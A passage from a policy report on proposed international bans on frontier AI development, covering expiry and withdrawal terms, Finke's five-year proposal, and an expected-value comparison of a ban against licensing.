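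Some ways of prolonging the agreement would increase those burdens. A cap on chip production, which the MIRI draft allows, would slow the growth in computing power but leave fewer chips for permitted work. Governments might also spend less on monitoring by making laboratories do more of the paperwork.

### Expiry and exit

Drafters also have to decide how the ban would end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined eight precedents, including nuclear, naval and environmental treaties. None set conditions for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Most instead dealt with countries that wanted to leave early, as the United States did in 2002 when it left a treaty limiting missile defences.

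Finke compares several conditions for relaxing a limit on computation. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify but is unrelated to whether AI has become safe, and companies might spend the final months preparing to race. Progress in safety is a more accurate test, but governments may disagree about whether researchers have made enough. A period without AI accidents is easier to check than progress in safety. But anyone who wanted the ban to continue could deliberately cause an accident, and a good record under restrictions is poor evidence of what would happen without them.

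Finke recommends a first term of five years for the agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If governments could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A country could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre has taken.

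A fixed term would help laboratories plan and require governments to justify continuing the restrictions. But five years is longer than many doctoral projects, so a term of that length would not protect a student whose subject became illegal. A test based on safety progress could prolong the ban if the research limits also slowed safety work. Finke's proposal concerns only the limit on computation. Drafters could give research limits a shorter term, so that governments would have to justify them separately.

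### How the verdict depends on the risk

Whether the extra cost of a ban is worthwhile depends on four quantities:

- *p* is the probability of catastrophe without either a ban or a milder measure.
- *r* is the share of that risk that the ban would remove.
- *a* is the share that the best milder measure would remove.
- *c* is the extra cost of the ban, including its collateral restrictions and forgone benefits, as a share of everything the catastrophe would destroy.

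On a simple calculation of expected benefits, the ban is better than licensing if *p* × (*r* − *a*) is greater than *c*. Suppose the risk (*p*) is 10%, and a ban would remove 60% of it (*r*) while licensing would remove 35% (*a*). The ban is then worth an extra cost (*c*) of up to 2.5% of what is at stake. The table gives this maximum for other assumptions.

| Risk without either measure (*p*) | Ban removes 5 points more of the risk | 25 points more | 75 points more |
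|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 0.025% | 0.075% |
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.25% | 0.75% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 12.5% | 37.5% |

The largest figure in the table is 7,500 times the smallest, so better estimates of the collateral costs will not settle the dispute between people at those extremes. Better estimates could change the minds of people in between. They also matter to someone who thinks the risk is 50%, because that person still has no reason to accept a restriction that adds nothing to safety. For the same reason, a person could support limits on chips but reject limits on research if the research limits would remove little additional risk.

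The effect of a ban is as uncertain as the risk itself. In one of Gan's simulations, two countries pause development for 24 months while continuing their safety research, then resume. The probability of catastrophe is 7% if the first country to complete the most advanced AI in the model can end the danger from the other's programme, but 79% if the other programme continues to completion. Unlike this pause, the halt in the MIRI draft would have no fixed end date. If MacAskill is right that a badly implemented ban could be harmful, *r* might even be negative, in which case the ban would be unjustified even without collateral costs.

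Some people reject this kind of calculation. A supporter of a ban may think nobody has the right to expose everyone to a serious risk of extinction without their consent, whatever the expected benefits. A critic may think governments should not restrict harmless people based on probabilities nobody can measure.
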